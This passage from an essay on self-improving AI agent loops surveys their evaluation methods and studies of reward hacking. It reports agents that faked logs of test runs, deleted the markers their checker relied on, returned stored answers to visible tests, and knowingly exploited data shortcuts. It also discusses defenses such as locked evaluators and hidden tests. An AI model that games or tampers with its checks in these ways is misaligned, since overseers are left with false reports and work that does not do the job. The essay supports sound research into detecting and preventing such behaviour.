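In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The base models, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents remain fixed.

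The extra freedom brought no visible benefit in coding. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagent improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the older Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. This is unsurprising, since people had written the older system's instructions specifically for coding.

The difference appeared in predicting whether a conference accepted or rejected a research paper, a task for which those instructions were unsuitable. Over five runs, the original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median accuracy of zero. A version whose instructions the researchers had rewritten for the task reached 59% and the hyperagent reached 71%, a difference that is not statistically significant. An editable meta agent therefore saved people the work of adapting the instructions, but this experiment does not establish that it could do better than they could.

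Guessing would get many of these decisions right, but the starting agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Part of the early progress on this task was therefore learning how to submit an answer.

A second experiment tested whether the meta agent itself had improved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had worked on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They then froze the meta agent and let it make 50 rounds of changes to the task agent. The score is the gain in accuracy from the initial task agent to the best one produced:

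| What the researchers transferred | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is the clearest evidence from any of these systems that a loop can improve its own ability to improve. The experienced meta agents had built general tools for making improvements, including a log of which versions did well and a memory file of lessons. One lesson in the file was that an earlier correction had gone too far, so the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

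The effect is partly inflated by the starting point, since the initial grader also scored zero for failing to use the required format. The advantage was much smaller in a longer comparison in which the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, loops that began with the experienced hyperagents reached 64% and loops that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Experience gave the loops a head start but did not clearly raise the level they eventually reached.

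AIDE², from the company Weco AI, shows a similar pattern. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for AI research tasks, much as autoresearch does. The outer loop rewrites the research agent's code to make it more efficient, and keeps a rewrite only if the new version does better on data the research agent never sees. In one eight-day run, the outer loop found seven successive improvements.

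Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an account by a consultancy that builds AI agents, adds that the run had 100 steps, with Claude Opus 4.7 driving the outer loop and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash the inner one. The resulting agents outperformed Weco's own research agent, which its staff had tuned for two years, on three benchmarks that the loop had not used. One of the new agents cut its prompts to a sixteenth of their former length and used the savings to run more trials. Every evaluation had a fixed dollar budget, so the gains could not come from spending more. The Darwin Gödel Machine's controls lacked this safeguard.

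In the main run, the outer-loop agent seems to have stayed the same. To test whether a better research agent is also a better improver, Weco put one of the improved agents in charge of the outer loop. According to Noqta, it converged in about 20 steps instead of 40, but its final result was not significantly better. Weco concluded that the system was not near an intelligence explosion.

Both experiments suggest that a loop which improves its improver saves compute without necessarily reaching better results. This is useful, since halving the number of steps roughly halves the total compute if each step uses the same amount. But self-sustaining acceleration would require each generation to make improvements possible that the previous one could not have reached at all, and neither experiment has shown that.

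Comparing the five designs side by side shows how the boundary moves:

| System | Open to editing | Frozen | What decides whether a rewrite stays | Size of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All software | Hardware | A proof that it helps | Theoretical |
| SICA | The agent's code, including its overseer | Base models, utility function | Every version stays on file, but the best one makes the next edit | 15 rounds, about $7,000 |
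| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | Base models, diagnosis step, archive rules | The new version can still edit code | 80 rounds, about $22,000 |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Base models, evaluator, parent selection | The new version runs | 100 rounds, about 84 million tokens |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Base models, outer-loop agent | A better score on hidden data | 100 steps, eight days |

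Letting the loop change more of itself does not guarantee a better result. In a side experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The hyperagents reinvented several well-known search strategies, including one that gives rarely tried options a bonus. Their average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-designed rule. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that keeping the human-designed rule fixed had limited the loop.

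### A check inside the editable code

Freezing the evaluator protects it only if everything it depends on is frozen too. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped build the system of that name, describes an early example. The agent sometimes wrote a fake log of its software tests running and passing, although it had never run them. The log then became part of the text that the agent worked from, so later steps relied on the false result.

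The researchers set the loop the goal of eliminating this fault. They changed the agent's code so that each real use of a tool left a special marker in the log. If the marker turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool instead of using one. An agent could earn up to two points on each of three tasks, and it could not see the checking functions.

In 150 rounds, the loop found one agent that scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting fabricated tool output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had been told to leave the checker's markers alone, but it removed the code that wrote them, so the checker found nothing even though the underlying fault remained.

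The checking functions had stayed hidden and intact, but they relied on markers written by a file that the agent was free to edit. The researchers caught the change because the archive preserves every modification. They found that such tampering was more common when they did not hide the checking functions. Hiding the functions therefore helped, but also barring the agent from editing the marker code would have prevented this form of tampering.

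AIDE² is a more benign example. Noqta reports that the loop found a bug in its own evaluation code and fixed it instead of exploiting it. The outcome was good, but the fix suggests that the loop could modify at least part of its evaluation code.

### Goals and first ideas

People also influence a loop by choosing where it starts. In SICA, later ideas were often variations on early ones. Robeyns and colleagues describe runs that kept returning to caching open files, after which the suggestions got worse. More rounds do not necessarily fix this, because each new editor reads the record of earlier attempts.

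Human directions can matter a great deal when the loop cannot revise them. In the paper-review experiment, replacing instructions written for coding with ones written for paper review raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's median accuracy from zero to 59%. The hyperagent started from an almost empty instruction and did at least as well, which suggests that good human directions matter less once a loop can write its own.

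The goal is harder to hand over. Anthropic has tested automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Their task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

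If the weak teacher scores 60%, and the student would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap. A recovered fraction of 0 means the student did no better than the teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

Anthropic argues that thousands of such agents working in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. But it points out that most alignment research, unlike this task, has no outcome that a program can grade. Extra agents therefore help most on problems that people have already found a way to score.

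### Better scaffold or better model?

All the systems that researchers have actually built froze their base models, so their gains come from scaffolds. That leaves open how much a better scaffold is worth once a better model arrives. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by putting other models into both the starting agent and the best agent that the loop had found:

| Benchmark | Base model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
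|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, and on SWE-bench they clearly do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold but gained 40 points in the evolved one, because it needed good tools to show its greater ability.

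The Polyglot results suggest the opposite. Switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the unmodified starting agent's score by 21 points, more than the 16.5 points the whole loop achieved. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold added only about one point, or roughly three of 225 tasks. Most of what the loop discovered seems to have compensated for weaknesses that the other models did not have.

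A scaffold can even make a model perform worse. Robeyns and colleagues also ran SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, using o3-mini as a reasoning assistant within the agent. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science. The agent as a whole averaged 76% and improved little over the run. In many cases the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps the loop added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

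A better score does not always come from a better design. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to make several attempts at a problem and have another model choose the best, which uses more inference compute per task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues confirm that their higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheap ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from spending more. SICA's utility function guards against this by penalizing the use of money and time.

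Comparisons with human designers are mixed. AIDE² outperformed an agent that experts had tuned for two years, and the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench performed about as well as the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. But in the Meta-Agent Challenge of June 2026, agents rarely matched human-designed baselines.

The largest gains may therefore come from changing the base model, which these systems kept fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite the training code of their own models, but they left this out because training such a model takes so much compute. They also fixed the archive rules to save compute, since a loop that searches for better ways of searching could need exponentially more. Some limits that appear to come from the initial design thus result from the compute budget, and a laboratory with a much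 larger budget could lift them.

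## How far can a fixed test take it?

Most of the loops described so far kept the same evaluator from start to finish. The evaluator is a loop's only source of information about which changes are better, so even an agent that follows every instruction and never tries to trick its test will stall once good and bad changes get the same score. A larger budget does not fix this by itself. Alex Iacob, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

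One possible cause is saturation, when every candidate gets top marks. In a control experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote research papers and improved from round to round, while the AI reviewer scoring them never changed. By the end the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so the writer could not score any higher.

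A noisy test instead gives equally good candidates different scores, so the loop rewards luck. A test with poor coverage may separate candidates reliably, but only on part of what matters. In an essay on the same work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) compare two recent coding benchmarks. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, whose tasks are rewritten so that models cannot have memorized them. Claude does better on FrontierCode, which measures whether code is good enough to merge. A loop could produce quite different agents depending on which benchmark its designers chose.

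More compute helps only with noise in the test scores, because repeating runs reduces it. A saturated test still needs harder questions, and a narrow one still needs different questions.

### The best of 650 equal variants

Suppose an agent writes 650 variants of a training program, all equally fast, and times each one once. The timings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The loop keeps the fastest. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give the expected size of the false gain:

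$$\text{false gain} = \sigma \, m_n$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 650 draws, $m_n$ is about 3.1, so the winner will look about 0.31 seconds faster than it is. METR's agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds, so this error would look like a 0.36% speedup.

Averaging eight runs of every variant divides the noise by the square root of eight and cuts the false gain to about 0.11 seconds, but it takes 5,200 runs instead of 650. Re-timing only the winner takes far fewer runs. Its lucky first timing doesn't affect the fresh runs, which will on average show no gain. METR's re-runs revealed two models' false progress in this way.

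Re-timing the winner doesn't help find a good variant that lost. If one of the 650 variants really is 0.1 seconds faster than the rest, it will come first only about 2% of the time when each variant is timed once, and about 40% of the time when each is timed eight times.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculate that a loop that keeps every new best score will accept about 4 worthless changes after 99 attempts and 6.5 after 1,000. The number grows slowly because each lucky record is harder to beat than the last. By the same formula, chance would have produced about four kept changes in the 83 autoresearch experiments on Karpathy's progress chart, which shows 15. Noise could explain some of them but hardly all. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is only roughly true when all the variants are scored on the same test data.

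### A test that wears out

Reusing the same questions creates another problem. Each decision to keep or reject a change gives the agent a little information about those particular questions, so its later proposals can become tailored to them.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest cover type. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples to test every proposal. Sun and colleagues then checked each accepted change on 50,000 examples not used in the loop, and counted it as false if it brought no improvement there. With 2,000 examples, about 20% of the changes accepted by a selection rule modeled on SICA were false, compared with about 18% for one modeled on the Darwin Gödel Machine and 20.7% for the worst rule.

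Their alternative, REUSE, made no false acceptances. It tells the agent only whether a change was accepted, never the score, and it demands stronger evidence as the run goes on. The smallest real improvement it can reliably detect is

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test questions, $d$ is the share of questions on which the old and new versions get different results, and $\delta$ is the risk of error allowed for this one comparison. REUSE starts with a total risk $\alpha$ for the whole run and divides it among all the comparisons that could have come up:

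$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

Here $t$ is the round, $p$ is the number of changes accepted so far, and $K$ is the number of candidates per round. With a total risk of 5%, eight candidates per round, 2,000 questions, and versions that differ on 10% of them, the loop can detect an improvement as small as 2.7 percentage points in the first round. By round 200, after three accepted changes, an improvement has to be at least 6.3 points to be detected. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about 11,000 questions.

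In this experiment, though, false acceptances did little damage. The simplest rule, which keeps whichever candidate scores highest, made 75 of them over 30 runs with 2,000 examples. Its final program was still 7.04 points better than the original on the hidden data, versus 7.02 for REUSE. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark reuse has often caused less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. Reusing the test may do more harm late in a run, when the remaining improvements are small.

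### A test that improves with the agent

In July 2026 the Cambridge team announced a method that lets the evaluator change. They named it the Red Queen Gödel Machine after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. It works in four steps:

1. The loop freezes an evaluator, such as an AI reviewer. An editing agent then produces new versions of a shared codebase, which contains the paper writer, the reviewer and the editing agent itself. The frozen reviewer scores the new writers.
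2. At a checkpoint, the loop tests the current reviewer and its rivals on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, these are papers with a known decision to accept or reject.
3. A rival takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher.
4. The loop erases every score the old reviewer gave, and scores earlier writers afresh when the search returns to them.

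The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of the accuracies that fit a reviewer's record. A rival that got nine of ten papers right would score 0.64, while a current reviewer that got 80 of 100 right would score 0.73 and keep its place.

Erasing the old scores is necessary because they reflect a standard that no longer applies. When the team kept them in a control run, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking. Re-scoring takes a lot of compute, so the gap between checkpoints doubles each time. This keeps total re-scoring to at most about twice the number of evaluations in the budget. With evenly spaced checkpoints, re-scoring would grow with the square of the budget.

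The team compared the method with a similar loop whose evaluator stayed fixed:

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen | What judged the final work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, share accepted | 21.8% | 38.8% | Four AI reviewers |
| Olympiad proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | Three AI graders |
| Polyglot coding tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% | Tests on 166 tasks |
| DeepSWE coding tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | Tests on 28 tasks |

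The result for papers is the most striking but also the least certain. No human expert read the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen run. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates still differ widely, at 25.7% and 42.0%. Without the team's own grader, the proof-writing agent's average falls to 4.03, just below the 4.08 of a hand-designed system.

The coding scores come from running the code, but the gains are only three tasks on Polyglot and two on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE gain also may not have come from a stricter test, because the loop wrote its best coding agent after the third of 11 reviewer changes, and every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Such a reviewer gives the search very little guidance. Improvements to code that the coder and reviewer shared may have contributed more to the gain.

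Iacob and colleagues also report that the search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens on Polyglot than the best earlier method, partly because asking a reviewer takes one query while testing a coding agent takes a long series of steps. On DeepSWE, however, the search used 587 million tokens before it produced its best coder, compared with 429 million for the fixed evaluator.

The largest saving, about 13-fold, came from using GPT-5.5 only to propose edits and a cheaper model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, to review. Accuracy stayed close to that of the all-GPT-5.5 version. But the same substitution is presumably possible in a loop with a fixed evaluator, and the team has tried it only on paper review. Nic Lane, a co-author, told the University of Cambridge that this was "a narrow result".

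### The limit moves to the answer key

People still choose the anchor and its answers, the rule for replacing evaluators, the checkpoints, the base models and the budget. The anchor alone guarantees that the evaluator eventually stops changing. If the loop measures accuracy exactly, each new evaluator has to get at least one more anchor item right than the last, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted items allows at most 100 replacements. An evaluator can also inherit the anchor's mistakes. If a conference tended to reject unusual papers, a reviewer trained to match its decisions would learn to reject them too.

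The Red Queen method therefore replaces one limit set by the designers, a test of the work, with another, a set of examples of good judgment. This is an advance for tasks like writing papers, where nobody can write a program that scores the work directly but many past decisions exist. The evaluator can apply what it learns from those decisions to any number of new papers.

Going beyond the anchor took another human decision. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator loop accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The team corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated the two groups about equally but judged only 80% of held-out human papers correctly, compared with 88% for the earlier reviewer. Which one is better depends on whether people care more about equal treatment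 or accuracy on human papers.

Other systems have no anchor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them the system changes its own evaluator, and eight of those report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes. In such a loop, a rising score may only mean that the test has become more lenient. An anchor makes it possible to compare successive evaluators but not the scores they give, so the Red Queen loop has to erase those scores. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also improve an agent's skills and its evaluation metric together, and they too check the metric against known answers.

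### From proofs to self-judgment

How long a loop can safely run without people depends a good deal on what kind of test it has. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the available signals from most to least reliable:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks proofs | Works only for claims that someone can state formally |
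| Running the work | Software tests, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong work can still pass |
| Learned judge | An AI reviewer | Limited by the judge's own competence |
| Self-judgment | A model's confidence in its answer | Confident mistakes count as successes |

Signals lower in the table cover more tasks but are less reliable, so a designer often has to choose between reliability and breadth.

Exact checks allow longer runs because a loop builds each change on the ones before it. If one accepted change in five is false, the chance that ten in a row are all genuine is only 11%, compared with 90% if one in 100 is false. A sound proof checker accepts no false proofs, so the thousandth result is as reliable as the first. An exact check also prevents candidates from winning through a lucky score.

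If a test also takes almost no compute to run, the loop can check every step and still use most of its compute for new ideas, without waiting for a person's verdict. In the Red Queen team's three main GPT-5.5 runs, by contrast, scoring candidates took about two-thirds of the tokens.

In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu find that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement are mostly near the top of the ranking. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google systems that score each candidate program automatically, have produced new mathematical constructions and faster code for Google's AI infrastructure. At the other end, they describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies critiqued their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round made it rise again.

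The survey presents the ranking as a pattern in the literature, "not a measured law". Tasks with exact checks, such as mathematics and coding, may also suit language models for other reasons, so the quality of the test may explain only part of the ranking. The Mirror Loop result is stronger evidence because that study changed the feedback and kept the models the same.

### Is open-ended improvement still bounded?

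Chen, Wang and Qu use "open-ended" only for loops that rewrite their own standards with no fixed outside reference. They conclude that such self-improvement remains bounded "on every side current evidence can measure". They cite Zenil's theoretical result that models trained on their own output degrade if the share of outside information shrinks toward zero.

That result applies to fewer loops than the conclusion might suggest. A loop that runs programs or experiments keeps getting outside information even if no person takes part. Chen, Wang and Qu accept that no practical system has to be completely closed. A bound may also be very high, and they point out that none of the theorems limits what anchored self-improvement could achieve when people set the direction.

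One loop in the survey adjusted when its test became unreliable. A-Evolve-Training ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model (the training that follows the initial pass over large amounts of text) for several weeks with no human involvement, though people had set the objective. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the system detected that its development score kept reaching new highs while its outside score did not move. It then began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate, which it could do only because it had a second measure for comparison.

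A second measure does not help if the loop keeps working on a question that is no longer worth answering. Chen, Wang and Qu call this problem "frame lock-in", and the loop's scores do not reveal it even when the evaluator is accurate.

The survey's evidence is also limited to what people have tried and published. Nearly all of its 1,250 papers study loops with a standard that people set, so they contain few attempts at open-ended improvement that could have succeeded. The survey covers work inside the leading companies only when the companies publish it. Its conclusion fairly describes the public record up to July 2026, but does not establish that the bound is permanent. Whether it is permanent depends partly on how little outside information a loop needs to keep improving, which Chen, Wang and Qu list as an open problem because nobody has measured it.

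## Does the loop pursue the goal or only the score?

The test weaknesses described so far would limit even an agent that tried only honest improvements. Agents also find ways to raise the score without doing the task.

People who start a loop have a goal, such as a compiler that handles any C program correctly. The evaluator measures a proxy for that goal, such as the share of 46 test programs that the compiler gets right. Only the proxy affects which changes the loop keeps. A written objective therefore rules out changes that lower the proxy, but it allows changes that raise it without helping the goal, or even while damaging it.

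Such gains are known as reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces to two overlapping faults. Sometimes the score is wrong, so a system can earn points within the rules without achieving the purpose. In other cases the score is reasonable, but a bug or a missing restriction lets the system bypass the task, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers that its checker relied on. Fixing the first fault means rewriting the score, while fixing the second means tightening the environment.

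An agent that exploits a badly chosen score stays within the limits of its initial design, because the evaluator ranks the hacked version higher. The design still restricts the loop to versions that score well, but those versions may not be useful.

### When more search makes the result worse

In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a C compiler. A search program collected many versions and favored those that passed the most visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. The search instead chose a version that compiled nothing and returned stored answers when it recognized the visible test programs. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

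With these scores, a bigger search can do more harm. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the fake and otherwise produces the genuine compiler. The chance of at least one fake in $n$ attempts is $1-0.99^n$, and the loop keeps any fake it produces.

| Attempts | Chance that the loop keeps a fake | Average visible score | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 53% | 43% |
| 10 | 10% | 57% | 39% |
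| 100 | 63% | 81% | 16% |
| 300 | 95% | 95% | 2% |

Someone who saw only the visible score would think the extra compute was helping. Repeating the test would not expose the fake, which scores 97% every time, though repetition does help catch candidates that win a noisy test by luck.

The example assumes that the genuine compiler never improves. If a genuine compiler could score 98% on the visible tests, a long enough search would find it and discard the fake. Whether more search helps or hurts therefore depends on whether a better solution or a shortcut is easier to find.

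### How often it happens

Rates of reward hacking in studies from 2026 range from zero to 84%, largely because researchers counted different things.

The highest rates come from an earlier paper by the Weco team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 made 100 rounds of changes to each of 53 programs. Forty-three were GPU kernels, which each carry out one operation on a graphics processor, and 10 solved problems such as scheduling and packing. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. For the other 10 programs, the agents saw results on a few test cases, and the researchers tested the programs on the full set.

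The team counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the real one did not. By this standard, 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the others were reward hacking. The problem grew with longer runs. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100.

This definition includes ordinary overfitting to a few test cases, and it can include a kernel that is faster in isolation but makes no measurable difference to training. Neither requires a trick, so the figures measure how often a loop raises its score without advancing its goal, not how often agents cheat. The first rate may matter more to someone deciding whether to trust an unattended loop.

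In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) used a set of rules to flag runs in which the agent took specific actions, such as taking answers from files outside the task, altering the measuring code or inventing intermediate results. Thaman gave 13 models 40 separate tasks each, such as cleaning data or speeding up code, as well as chains of up to seven linked steps. The rules flagged 0% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 11.8% by OpenAI's o3 and 13.9% by DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

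Training may explain part of the spread. R1-Zero learned mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives an automatic reward for what works. DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model but learned mainly from examples, and its rate was 0.6%. All of the training after the base model differed between the two, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

Thaman also made the honest work two to ten times as demanding while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The rate of shortcut-taking rose for all 13 models, to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 19.6% for o3. In the chains, it rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check. Both findings fit the compiler example, which ended in a shortcut because honest work was harder.

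The study closest to autoresearch is Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*. They gave agents a dataset, one file to edit, an evaluator the agents could not change, and instructions adapted from Karpathy's. Seven agents, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each did 180 tasks. Every dataset contained a planted shortcut. In one type of task, each record belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict was

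$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the record's 50 known features, and $\beta$ is the weights that a model can legitimately learn. The offset $b_e$ is unique to entity $e$ and unrelated to its features. The same entities appeared in the training data and the visible test, so an agent could estimate each offset by averaging that entity's known values. The hidden test used new entities, whose offsets could not be estimated this way.

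Two AI judges, which also saw the hidden scores, classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Opus 4.6. In the runs that both judges classified as hacks, the transcripts of six of the seven agents nearly always showed awareness of the shortcut. In about a third of its hacked runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned whether the shortcut was valid but submitted the result anyway.

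Whether all of this was hacking is debatable. The instructions told the agents to "get the lowest rmse" (a measure of prediction error), and using a customer's past behavior to predict that customer's future behavior is good statistics. It is a mistake only if the user wants predictions for new customers. But in half of the runs, the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts, and the rate in those runs was still 54.0%.

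Prasad and colleagues also ran the original autoresearch with five agents and found no cheating, even when they told the agents that funding depended on the results or set unreachable targets. They attribute this to autoresearch's detailed instructions and its rule that the agent must log every experiment, but the BaitBench agents had to log their experiments too. They also suggest that training a language model offers endless small, legitimate changes to try, so an agent is less likely to need a shortcut.

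In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 on 13 long research tasks. The agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, so the team had to insert artificial hacks into records that had none to get enough examples.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Rate | What counted as a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | 3 | 53 | 73.8% on kernels, 46.8% on the rest | A visible gain without a real one |
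| Thaman | 13 | 40 per model, plus chains | 0 to 13.9% | A forbidden action in the log |
| Prasad and colleagues | 7 | 180 per model | 57.1% | The verdict of two AI judges |
| Li, Jin and colleagues | 2 | 13 | Rare when forbidden | Subverting the measurement |

Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the first two rows. Thaman flagged none of its standard runs, while the Weco team counted 84% of its kernel runs as hacks. A low hack rate on one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict how the same model will behave in a different loop.

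### Forbidding it

The easiest response is to state the rule in the instructions. In BaitBench, this lowered the average rate by 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the effect came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Prasad and colleagues then asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. The rate was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

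The Weco team tried a similar intervention in which the model reviewed its own record for signs of hacking. Reviews after 15% of steps cut the hacking rate on kernel problems from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not help. There is no obvious reason why only the middle frequency would work, so chance may have played a part. Reviewing after every new best score cut the rate on kernel problems to 59.1% but raised it on the scheduling and packing problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

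Instructions have worked better in other experiments. In *Reproducing METR’s RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, o3 hacked a training task in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction that described the situation more fully reduced the hacking to three runs in ten. Prasad and colleagues also experimented with PostTrainBench, in which agents fine-tune a small language model. When they removed four rules against specific cheats, such as training on the test questions, four of five runs cheated, compared with none of the four runs that had the rules.

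One possible explanation is that a ban on a specific act is easier to follow than a ban on a statistical pattern. "Do not train on the test set" leaves little to interpret, whereas the agent has to judge whether a feature will still be useful on new data. Bans on specific acts help only against cheats that somebody has thought of. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a loop for writing GPU kernels that gives its agents such guidance but relies on code inspection and isolation to enforce it.

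### Locking the evaluator

Making the evaluator read-only is much more effective against tampering. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, improve programs that classify loans, images and film reviews. When the agents could edit the scoring code, they tampered with it in half of the runs. When the researchers scored the work with a clean copy outside the agents' workspace, no tampering succeeded.

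The median run took 25 to 31% longer. Full protection added only about 2% with a control agent that made no edits, so most of the extra time came from the additional rounds of checking that active agents triggered.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks. When they locked the evaluator but left the test data readable, every attack still succeeded by using the test data. Every attack also succeeded when they blocked access to the data but left the evaluator open. The attacks stopped only when the researchers both locked the evaluator and blocked access to the data.

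Thaman tested a broader package of protected scoring files, less access to other files, checks on every step and randomized intermediate results. The package cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 88%. Agents still completed about as many tasks correctly (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before). The most effective single measure, protecting the scoring itself, achieved a relative reduction of about 42%.

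BaitBench's evaluator was read-only from the start, but agents still hacked more than half of the runs because the shortcut was in the data. No permission setting can block that shortcut, since the agent needs the data to do its job.

### Hiding a second test

A held-out test can expose shortcuts of either type. SpecBench uses one to measure hacking across 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each required feature separately. The hidden ones combine the same features, as real users would, and add no new requirements. The measure is

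$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. The fake compiler's $\Delta$ is 97 percentage points.

In about 2,000 runs costing almost $39,000, nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests and differed only on the hidden ones. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 points with every search strategy Zhao and colleagues tried. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

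Deliberate exploits such as the fake compiler were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when used together. One agent, without trying to deceive anyone, built a database that handled every type of query in the visible tests but passed only 35% of the hidden tests, because its parts did not share information.

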